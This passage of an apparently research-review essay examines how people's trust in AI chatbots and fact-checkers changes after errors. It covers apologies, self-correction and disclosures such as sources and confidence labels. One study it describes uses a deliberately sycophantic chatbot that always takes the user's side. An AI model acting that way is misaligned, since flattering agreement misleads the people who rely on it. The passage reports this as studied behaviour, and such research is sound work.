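
Thirty-three of the 39 entries are claims that at least one model got wrong before Full Fact published, and 27 of those are about pictures or videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake image of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. OpenAI objected that the reporters had sent links to social media posts instead of the images, and had not used the consumer version of ChatGPT. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the current Gemini website consistently debunked the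 same claims.

Some of the errors disappeared once the models could read Full Fact's articles. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture later rejected it. Grok stopped attributing an invented remark to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then said he was not the mayor. In six cases a model repeated an error or made a new one after the article came out.

Someone who asked about the Ryanair picture on the first day and believed the answer would have had no reason to ask again, and so would not have seen the correction. Someone who asked twice would have known, without checking any sources, that one of the two contradictory verdicts was wrong. But they couldn't have told from the contradiction alone which one it was, and might have started to doubt the correct verdict.

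Answers also vary when there is no breaking news. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old information as current, gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, or gave inconsistent answers to the same question, which a user who asked it only once would not see.

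### Blame for the outlet named in the answer

People who catch an error don't always hold the chatbot responsible. The BBC surveyed 2,000 people across the UK about mistakes in AI-generated news, and Ponsford reports that 35% agreed the news source should be held responsible for them. When asked who should act, 36% said AI providers should ensure answers are accurate, 31% wanted the government or regulators to set and enforce rules, and 23% said news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name.

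The BBC concludes that an AI error can reduce confidence in the outlet named beside it. The survey figures don't establish this, because they measure opinions about responsibility. Even people asked directly how an error would change their trust can only predict their reaction. They may overestimate it, since in the CBC experiment trust fell only slightly even though the outlet itself had made the mistake.

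The survey could also understate the problem, because people can only blame the AI for mistakes they know it made. For example, someone might read Meta AI's answer about the Ukrainian soldiers and learn a week later that the story is false. They may well conclude that Meta AI accurately reported a false story from *Le Point*, and lose trust in the magazine but not in Meta AI.

To find out what actually caused an error, people would have to look for the original article, and few do. Across 27 markets, 4% of people say they always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. Part of the gap exists because fewer people use chatbots for news.

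Blaming the outlet is sometimes right, because the chatbot may have retrieved a mistaken article and summarised it accurately rather than invented the error. NPR found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

### What people say they did after an error

Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, to describe their experiences with ChatGPT in a written online survey in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who had used such a tool, 68% said they had come across a hallucination. About half (49%) said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one.

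The researchers conclude that hallucinations made people cautious to a degree that depended on the situation, rather than mistrustful of everything. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but trusted it only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Another was more likely to check an answer when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed stranger. This is close to the rule that an answer is worth checking when the expected harm from a mistake exceeds the effort of checking.

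The percentages are less reassuring than the comments, since half of the participants lost some trust. The share may be higher among people who had noticed a hallucination. About a third of participants had never noticed one or weren't sure. If they also answered the trust question and all reported no change, about three-quarters of those who had noticed one lost some trust. This is an upper limit, because a few people lost trust only when they saw the survey's own example.

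Far fewer people reported using ChatGPT less. Two said they now used it only as a supporting tool, and another had gone back to googling. Someone else wrote, "It made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less." The main change seems to have been in checking, with 38% saying they always verified answers and 51% saying they sometimes did.

Those last figures are hard to believe because browsing records show that people rarely open a chatbot's sources. People can verify an answer in other ways, such as with a search engine or their own knowledge. But the researchers also noticed that some participants claimed to verify everything and then admitted accepting ChatGPT's summaries without question.

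Like the *GhostCite* survey, this one probably missed people who had given up on AI. The researchers also recruited partly through their own university, where many people probably use AI regularly.

### One person who abandoned the checker

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* comes closer to observing behaviour after an error. Its 22 participants thought aloud while checking claims in an article about the film industry. They could use an automatic checker that ran on GPT-4.1, an AI chat, a table of the underlying data and a chart-building tool, in any order.

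The checker was nearly perfect only on true claims. It was right 12 times out of 29 on misleading claims, and wrong all five times on a claim that the data couldn't settle. Overall it was wrong 23 times out of 79, so its mistakes may explain more of the conflicts that eroded participants' trust than its record on true claims suggests.

One participant, P13, at first let the AI go first. After the checker gave a wrong verdict early on, P13 stopped using it for the rest of the session and relied mostly on charts. The researchers describe this as trust that collapsed permanently after a single error, but the session lasted only about 24 minutes.

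The case shows that one detected error can be enough to make someone stop using an AI fact-checker, but it gives almost no information about how common this is. Eighteen of the participants used the checker, and one quit. Even if they were a random sample of users, that result would fit a true quitting rate anywhere from under 1% to about 27%. The rate among people who catch an error would be higher, and the study doesn't report how many others noticed one.

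P13's decision may also have been sensible for a newcomer, since this checker was right only 71% of the time. P13 was able to use the chart tool, which was one click away, but P17 found making charts "too much of a mental task" and had to rely on AI tools that the researchers say such participants trusted less. Whether a person stops using a fact-checker after an error depends partly on what else they can use.

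Most of the other participants combined AI and manual checks. Nine tended to start with the AI and confirm its answer by hand, six started by hand, and four ran both at once. Participants opened the chart tool 55 times after the checker had finished. P24 started by hand and gradually let the checker run in the background, the opposite of P13's shift.

Despite all this checking, participants were right on only 15 of the 29 verdicts on misleading claims, three more than the checker. Most of the misses came from one claim, which used the true statistic that dramas have the highest average rating to conclude that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories. A chart of the ratings would confirm the statistic but would not show that the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The participants also had unusually good data skills and knew that researchers were watching.

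### Asking Grok in public

On X, users can tag Grok in a reply to ask whether a post is true, and Grok answers underneath, usually within seconds. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a 10% random sample of these requests from January and February 2026 (47,899 requests). Of the posts Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true, so wrong verdicts on accurate posts matter as much in practice as wrong verdicts on false ones.

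Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. So for about seven answers in ten, users had no citation to check and could learn that a verdict was wrong only from another source.

It can be difficult to establish that an AI fact-checker has made an error. According to Wack and Warren's summary, Renault and colleagues compared Grok's verdicts on 188 posts with those of three professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. A user who sees a professional contradict Grok therefore has good reason to look closer, but Grok isn't necessarily wrong.

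Requests to Grok are also an imperfect measure of reliance. Wack and Warren used an AI model to sort the requests, and it classified 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no question. Some people tag Grok to mock whoever wrote the post. A person who thinks Grok is unreliable might still tag it when they expect its answer to support their view.

Because exchanges with Grok are public, other users could also learn of its mistakes. But Bobek and colleagues studied 169,137 requests and replies and found that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences, so in most cases few bystanders would see a mistake.

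### Does distrust turn into disuse?

Use of chatbots for news has grown while these audits made headlines. The share of people who use them for news every week doubled in a year to 6%, according to Reuters Institute figures cited by Forum AI. But total use can grow even if many people quit after catching an error, as long as more people start. People also use chatbots for news more in countries where they trust chatbot news more, according to The Decoder, but trust could be either the cause or the result of use.

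People's reasons for using chatbots suggest that many would tolerate some errors. In a Reuters Institute survey, 39% said that AI is faster than other ways of getting news, and 36% used it to summarise complicated stories. Because a chatbot is still fast after a wrong answer, someone who values speed could lose trust in it but keep asking, as several of Ryser and colleagues' participants did.

Counting requests before and after a publicised error is a seriously flawed test of how the error changed reliance. Many of the errors on Full Fact's list came during breaking news, such as the war with Iran, when people also have more to ask about. Requests could therefore rise after an error even if everyone who heard of it became more wary.

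Following the same people over time would be better, and X's public records make that possible. Community Notes, which volunteers write and X displays under some misleading posts, sometimes contradict Grok. In Wack and Warren's sample, fewer than 2% of the posts that Grok judged accurate, under 200 in all, carried a note calling them misleading. The sample covers a tenth of the requests from two months, so a full year could supply several thousand such posts.

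Researchers could check whether people who asked Grok about a post, and had its verdict contradicted by a note, tagged Grok less often in the following month than people whose verdicts were not contradicted. They would have to allow for users who never saw the note, since the first note on a post typically came about half an hour after the request to Grok, and X displays notes later still. They would also need to exclude mocking requests and check whether Grok or the note was right.

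## Experiments on what restores trust after an error

Trust repair means anything said or done after an error to restore trust, such as an apology, a correction or better performance. For example, when a user tells a chatbot that one of its sources doesn't exist, the chatbot typically apologises and offers another. Most experiments on trust repair measure how people feel about the system afterwards. Few measure whether people rely on the system again, and even fewer measure whether they rely on it when it is right.

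### A chatbot that corrects itself

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people talk for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, and participants rated how much they believed it. After more small talk, one group read a correction on a web page, another got it from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and the third got it from Drew. Participants then rated Drew from 1 to 7.

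| Source of the correction | Fall in false belief (points) | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Expert chatbot | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences in belief could easily be chance, so the three corrections worked about equally well. But people trusted Drew about 0.8 points more when it had corrected itself. The experiment was small, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4 points. Judging from the test statistics, the researchers analysed data from only about 102 of the 120 people.

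Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that did not damage Drew's credibility. They can't establish this from their design, because every participant heard the false claim and then saw a correction, so nobody rated an error-free Drew. If an error-free Drew would have scored 5.6, self-correction fully protected its reputation. If it would have scored 6.2, Drew lost trust in all three groups. If it would have scored 4.8, the outside corrections did no harm, and self-correction made Drew look better than if it had never erred. The last possibility is plausible, since Bluvstein and colleagues (2024), whom Sen and Lee cite, found that people saw agents that corrected their own errors as more capable than error-free ones.

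People may also think well of whoever has just told them something true. Drew gave the accurate evidence at the end in the self-correction group, while Dr. Kerry gave it in the expert group. People in the expert group rated Dr. Kerry 5.29 for trustworthiness and 5.59 for expertise, both higher than their ratings of Drew.

One participant in the self-correction group said that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". But Drew had not learned anything, because the researchers had scripted both the mistake and the correction.

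Within the self-correction group, people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation was close to zero in the other two groups. Sen and Lee therefore advise designers to build rapport, so that a chatbot's later corrections are more persuasive. But rapport may make its errors more persuasive too. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a friendly tone roughly doubled people's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer.

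### When an admission is worth something

Drew raised its mistake without prompting, and a fact-checker that does this gives users a good reason to trust it more. Suppose a fact-checker gets 10 of every 100 verdicts wrong and later corrects half of those mistakes. Of the 95 verdicts it leaves standing, 5 are wrong, so an uncorrected verdict is right about 95% of the time instead of 90%.

Now suppose that the fact-checker admits mistakes only when users complain, and that users catch one error in five. It corrects 2 of the 10 errors, so 8 of the remaining 98 verdicts are wrong and about 92% are right. This small improvement comes entirely from errors that users had already caught, so they learn nothing new from the admissions.

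### Apologies for an invented source

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compares apologies that a chatbot makes only after a user complains. The 162 people in the analysis read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice, who caught one of three mistakes. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking, suggested nursing or teaching as a career because Alice was a woman, or cited a paper on mindfulness that didn't exist. Participants then chose between apologies shown in pairs. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry", an explanatory one also gave the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged the trouble the mistake might have caused.

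People preferred explanatory apologies overall and rote ones least. After the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, partly because the explanatory one blamed the training data and sounded like an excuse. After the invented citation, the explanatory apology did best, but none of the differences met the researchers' threshold for significance.

Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot to be right next time after it gave a wrong booking time than after it invented a citation. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an invented source should lower trust more than a wrong answer, although the booking error was a time-zone mix-up, which is unusually easy to forgive. The mistakes did not differ significantly in how angry people expected to be or how likely they were to stop using the chatbot.

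In their comments on the invented citation, about 20% said their trust would depend on how the chatbot did next, 20% accepted that AI has limits, 18% expressed distrust and 15% expected to use it differently. One person said they wouldn't be angry "because it's one mistake" but probably wouldn't use the chatbot again because they would expect another.

The study can't show that any apology restores trust, because every conversation people saw included both an apology and a correct replacement, for which Alice thanked the chatbot. Their choices show which wording they liked best once the problem was solved.

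The explanatory apology for the citation error said that the chatbot answers from patterns in its training data "without realtime verification". A user who took this seriously should trust the next citation less, since the cause of the error remains. Some participants who rejected explanatory apologies said that the explanation made the chatbot less credible. A designer who wanted high trust ratings might cut the explanation, though it is the only part of the apology that would help users judge later answers.

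### Robots that keep failing

Most research on repeated apologies comes from experiments with robots, whose mistakes are usually easy to see. In one, 240 people worked with a robot that responded to its mistakes with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored its trustworthiness (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot*, 2023).

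*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that trust in a robot falls more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler attempts at repair. A chatbot that says "I'll check my sources from now on" may be unable to keep that promise in the user's next conversation.

People are probably right to discount a robot's repeated apologies. One mistake in a long run of successes is little evidence against the robot, but three in a short session make a poor record that an apology doesn't change.

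Admitting a mistake still works better than ignoring it. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed on three of them. It froze, put a piece in the wrong place, or moved its arm as though holding a piece it had failed to pick up. The robot then either carried on as if nothing had happened, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix any problem, or named the fault and, where there was something to fix, tried to fix it.

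Trust in the robot averaged 6.66 out of 7 after a first puzzle without errors and 5.69 after the first failure, then changed little. When the robot misplaced or dropped a piece, both a vague admission and a full explanation with a repair led to higher trust than silence. The two worked about equally well, though the study was so small that it could have missed a moderate difference. When the robot froze, admitting it made no clear difference.

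An explanation may also need time to work. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that at one point declined to help. It told half of them "I'm busy" and the other half that it had to help someone leave the building first. Trust fell by 3.9 points on a ten-point scale in the first group and 3.2 in the second, so the explanation did little to limit the initial loss. By the end of the game, trust stood at 6.21 without the explanation and 7.89 with it, close to where it had been before the refusal. The robot had refused a request rather than made an error, and its explanation was true. But the result suggests that most of these studies, which give people a questionnaire straight after an apology, could miss some of the apology's effect.

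### When somebody else catches the error

A different person or system can also correct the error. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied this with a human adviser who made the error and an AI assistant that could catch it. The 157 participants played students planning a semester. In half of the conditions, the adviser at first missed that one of the participant's courses was invalid. Depending on the condition, the assistant then flagged the problem automatically, the adviser asked the assistant to check, or the adviser found the problem in a rule book without AI. All participants ended up with a correct schedule.

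The adviser's mistake lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to use that adviser again. Catching the mistake did not significantly raise trust in the AI. The follow-up study *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 166 new people and an ultrasound technician scanning for blood clots. In the two studies combined, mistakes lowered all eight measures of how people saw the human expert, while trust in the AI hardly depended on whether the expert had made a mistake.

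So the source that makes a mistake loses trust, and the source that corrects it gains little. If the same holds when an AI fact-checker is wrong, a note or article that exposes its error would lower trust in it without much increasing trust in the source that was right. In both experiments, however, the AI was always right when it intervened, and participants may have expected it to be.

Like Drew, the adviser who found the problem in the rule book had corrected their own mistake. People still trusted that adviser less than one who made no mistake, and were less willing to return. The loss was, if anything, larger than when the AI caught the mistake, although the differences between the three kinds of correction could be due to chance. The CBC also lost a little trust when it retracted its own story. These two results suggest that correcting your own mistake does not undo the damage, but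 Bluvstein and colleagues found that it can make an agent seem more capable than one that made no mistake. People may treat a chatbot's self-correction differently from a person's.

### Letting people adjust the answer

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they had some control over its forecasts. In their first study, 288 people forecast how well 20 high school students had done on a maths test. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

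People were more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a later study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5, and 68% by up to 2.

Those people chose before seeing the model's results. The fourth study is closer to trust repair because its 818 participants used an assigned method for ten forecasts, learned how far off the forecasts had been, and then picked a method for ten more. After seeing the results, people who had to use the model's exact forecasts became less satisfied and less confident, while those who could adjust the forecasts did not change significantly in either respect. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to rely entirely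 on the model, compared with 12% of those who had not.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts, without seeing the model's | 24.5 |

People chose their own method, so better forecasters may have favoured some of these options. But the model forecast much better than unaided people, and giving people control led more of them to use it. Giving control is one of the few repair methods with evidence that it improves reliance as well as attitudes.

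However, control made people less sensitive to bad results, even though those who could adjust the model's output without limit had done worse in the first round than those who couldn't adjust it. This tolerance is useful when the model is better than its users, but it could keep them using a bad one. Dietvorst and colleagues say they can't be sure that people would accept a much worse model on the same terms.

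Users can't adjust a true-or-false verdict by 2 percentiles. An AI fact-checker could instead let them lower its stated confidence, or remove a source and run the check again. But people would probably remove the sources they disliked, and get verdicts closer to what they already believed.

### When repair makes calibration worse

An apology doesn't change how often a fact-checker is right, so if it raises trust, it can leave the user with a more mistaken idea of the system than before. This is the main objection to trust repair, and whether it holds depends on how the user reacted to the error.

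The experienced user from the earlier example should lower their estimate of the fact-checker's accuracy from 90% to 86% after catching an error. If they overreact and drop to 70%, an apology that brings them back up to 85% improves their calibration. But if they had correctly settled on 86%, an apology that raises their estimate to 95% makes their calibration worse.

The same apology can likewise raise or lower a user's accuracy, depending on how often the system is right. The wary user in the first worked example followed half of the verdicts from a system that was right on 16 claims out of 20, and got 10 answers right. If an apology persuades them to go back to following three-quarters of the verdicts, right and wrong alike, they get 13 right. If the system is right on only 8 of the 20, roughly the automatic checker's accuracy on misleading claims in *Fact-Check Your Information*, the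 user gets 10 answers right while wary and 9 after the apology.

Restoring trust could do more harm than good if most people rely too much on AI even after seeing its errors. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, even people who knew that the chatbot had been consistently wrong kept relying on it more than chance would predict, unless they were already very confident in their own answers. An apology could restore little useful reliance in people who still rely on a chatbot this much.

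Few of these studies come close to detecting miscalibration, which requires comparing the repaired system with an unrepaired one and recording what people do next, including whether they follow the system when it is wrong.

| Study | Compared with no error, or with trust before it? | Compared with an error and no repair? | What people did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and Lee | No | No | Not measured |
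| Ashktorab and colleagues | No | No | Not measured |
| Tabatabaei and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| Webb and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No | Intended reuse only |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Choice of method and its accuracy |
| Pareek and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Agreement with the AI |

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), in the last row, is the best test of the objection. An AI labelled pictures of animals or shapes for 300 people, who said whether each label was accurate. Anyone could judge the labels for familiar things such as cats and circles, but participants could not identify the obscure animals or made-up shapes. The AI was accurate at first, then unreliable, then accurate again. Just before the final phase it apologised,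 denied responsibility, promised to do better, announced an update to its model, or said nothing.

In the final phase the AI was equally accurate for everyone, but trust depended on what it had said. Better answers alone restored only part of the lost trust. Trust recovered most after the announced update, ending higher than it had started. The apology was the next most effective, then the promise, silence and the denial. If a given trust score means the same thing in every group, at most one of the five groups' trust levels can match the AI's real accuracy.

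Trusting the AI more after the update may be reasonable, since an update is a reason to disregard its earlier errors. The AI improved in every group, so no participant saw an AI that announced an update and kept making mistakes. Pareek and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that words alone can change trust, but not how much people would rely on an AI that falsely claimed to have improved.

As the AI got worse at the pictures participants could check, they did sensibly rely on it less for the ones they couldn't. A user can test a fact-checker the same way, by asking about subjects they know well, but this works only if it is about as reliable on subjects they don't.

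None of these experiments shows that an AI fact-checker's self-correction improves reliance. Sen and Lee's participants never had to decide whether to accept another claim from Drew. Accepting more of its claims would have been an improvement only if the extra claims were mostly true.

An explanation is more likely to help if it gives people something to reason with. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding an explanation to an AI's answer made people more confident but no more accurate. On questions from the law school admission test, explanations written by a language model produced both the highest agreement with right answers and the highest rate of overruling wrong ones. "I'm sorry, I made a mistake" doesn't help a user decide which later verdicts to doubt, whereas "I found no report on this and relied on an article about a different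 city" gives them a reason to be careful with local news.

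## Experiments on disclosure and sourcing

A fact-checker can help users judge its answers by showing its sources, a confidence figure or a warning with each one, without waiting for complaints. These disclosures affect how many errors users catch and how much each error surprises them.

These practices are useful if they widen the gap between the share of right verdicts that users follow and the share of wrong verdicts they follow. If both shares fall, as they did for the warier user in the first worked example, the practice has only made people distrust verdicts in general.

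### Evidence beside the verdict

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, ran one of the few disclosure experiments that used actual fact-checking. Their 208 participants saw eight claims from sites such as Snopes and Full Fact. For each claim, an AI system gave a true or false verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same page before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research.

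One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and the third read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. If doing more research counts as the correct response to a wrong verdict, participants responded correctly to 69% of the claims. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence contributed.

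Participants read much more evidence than people do in most other studies. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The documents were on the same page and took one click to open. Participants also had up to five minutes per claim and little other information, so ordinary users would presumably read less. Explanations partly replaced reading, since 83% of the group without them opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups that saw them.

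Participants used 63% of the verdicts shown with high certainty and 47% of those shown with low certainty. Favoring the high-certainty verdicts didn't help them, because the researchers had made high certainty equally common among right and wrong verdicts.

Participants rated their trust in the system after the last claim. Those who trusted it more had followed it more often (a correlation of 0.425) and had used the evidence less (−0.29). The paper also lists negative correlations between trust and following the AI within each group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), which are hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation. They probably describe the use of evidence instead, since their average is −0.29.

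As with checking citations, people's level of trust could be a cause or a result of checking the evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", while another trusted the AI less when its decision contradicted the evidence. If trust usually determines who checks, showing evidence mostly helps people who already doubt the system, and the people who rely on it most will keep missing its errors.

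### Articles, passages and explanations

Irons and colleagues compared three ways of helping people check an AI system's answers. Their 162 participants each judged 15 details, such as where a study took place, taken from three news articles about threatened animals. One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the detail, and the third read an explanation written by a second AI.

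The researchers report how often each group accepted a detail and how often it judged correctly. Since about 30% of the details were wrong, we can use these figures to estimate how often each group accepted correct details and how often it accepted wrong ones. With the full article, for example, people accepted 71.5% of the details and judged 85.7% correctly, so they accepted about (0.3 + 0.715 − 0.857) / 0.6, or 26%, of the wrong ones.

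| Support | Right details accepted | Wrong details accepted | Time per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three matching paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 33.0 seconds |
| AI-written explanation | 98% | 60% | 25.4 seconds |

People who saw the paragraphs distinguished right details from wrong ones as well as those who saw the full article, in about 28% less time. They were also more suspicious of everything, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out information they needed. People who saw explanations were fastest but missed three times as many errors as those who saw the paragraphs.

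The comparison puts explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers told the second AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes said an answer was wrong anyway. But an AI fact-checker that explains its own verdict does much the same, since it justifies whatever it has concluded.

Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups (86%, 83% and 81%), and the differences could be due to chance. Most of the details were right, which favours people who accept nearly everything, so those who read explanations did no worse than the others. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, those who read explanations would judge 92% of answers correctly, compared with 89% for the full article and 84% for the paragraphs. Readers of explanations would do better than readers of the full article whenever the system was right more than about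 82% of the time.

If the developer of a good fact-checker measured only overall accuracy, they might therefore choose the design that hides the most errors. That design may be acceptable for football results but not for questions about medicines. It also gives users a false picture of the system. People who read explanations rated their trust in the AI's answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups, although the answers were equally accurate.

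The full article was most useful for details that summarised the whole text, such as the study's main finding. People who had the article judged these details more accurately than people who read explanations. A fact-checker could show a passage for a simple figure and point to the whole document for a broader claim.

### General warnings and AI labels

General warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" are the easiest for organisations to add, but *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research relevant to systems such as customer service chatbots, found that they had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial it covers, by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), the ChatGPT warning did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues (2025), discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it,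 but AI-generated misinformation influenced them just as much.

Bo and colleagues (2025) tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that left readers to work out the conclusion. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people rely on AI more appropriately.

More specific warnings look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them detect its errors in three tasks. An AI fact-checker might similarly say that it often misjudges pictures posted in the last few hours. Users would then have a reason to doubt those verdicts and not the others, which could widen the gap between their reliance on correct and incorrect verdicts.

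*The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers in finance and medicine, suggests that people may stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly, or take them as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. People also learn little from a general warning. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who saw no AI label still knew they had talked to a chatbot, and about 30% of them remembered a label that had not been there.

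Telling people in that experiment that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced persuasion. The chatbot discussed policy questions, which often have no right answer, so the result can't show whether people resisted bad arguments more than good ones. If a fact-checker disclosed that it was meant to correct a false belief, its accurate corrections might also become less effective, though a similar warning made no clear difference in Costello and colleagues' study of conversations about conspiracy theories.

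In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it was sycophantic, and some also read about the harm this can do. The warnings, though specific, changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

Labels identifying text as AI-written can lower belief in it even when it is accurate. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income on a page designed to look like BBC News. A line stating that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy but did not change support for it or concern about misinformation.

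The label's effect was smaller among people who had first read a short description of generative AI. The researchers collected the data in mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the effect may have shrunk since. Everyone read accurate-looking articles about the same policy, so the experiment measures general distrust, not whether a label helps people reject errors.

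### Statements of uncertainty

A confidence figure could widen the gap if it were lower for wrong answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested figures like those current models produce. Its 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI system that was wrong on four of them. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Everyone could open links or search the web.

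| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% |
| Individual words | 89% | 57% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Highlighting words made them agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Showing a score for each step cut the share of answers for which people clicked a link from 56% to 32%, and the share for which they searched the web from 34% to 25%. People may have felt that the scores made it unnecessary to check the answers themselves.

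The researchers deliberately left the model's confidence scores uncorrected, and such scores are often too high. Players in Dhuliawala and colleagues' game quickly learned to use confidence scores because the scores were informative and the game showed them every result. Users of an AI fact-checker get neither informative scores nor a record of whether it was right unless its developer tests the scores against real verdicts.

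Hedges written into the answer may work better. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's trust in an AI system and made them more accurate, though the results depended heavily on the wording.

Greta Warren also led a much larger experiment that measured trust before and after people learned whether an answer was right. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 Americans one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions gave a wrong answer. Some versions included a high or low confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or a sentence about whether sources agreed.

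Before learning the truth, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62. Right and wrong answers received almost exactly those ratings, respectively, so the confidence labels affected people's judgement as much as the truth did. The labels had similar effects on right and wrong answers.

Then participants learned whether the chatbot had been right. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The loss was about three times the gain, which is the ratio the counting benchmark gives for someone who expected the system to be right three times in four. The loss was also about twice the largest in Freel and colleagues' experiment, probably because participants had seen only one answer from this chatbot, like a new user whose first check finds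 a mistake.

Errors shown with high confidence reduced trust more than errors shown with low confidence, but apparently only slightly. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence indicators and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no significant difference to trust.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence figure meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A figure of 85% could then discourage users from checking for the errors implied by the remaining 15%.

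A system can instead suggest where to look, which a confidence percentage leaves to the user. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, explains the doubt and suggests what to do about it. In a very small study of 18 people with limited time for checking, the tool made them more efficient than ordinary confidence cues did.

### Quotations, working links and missing sources

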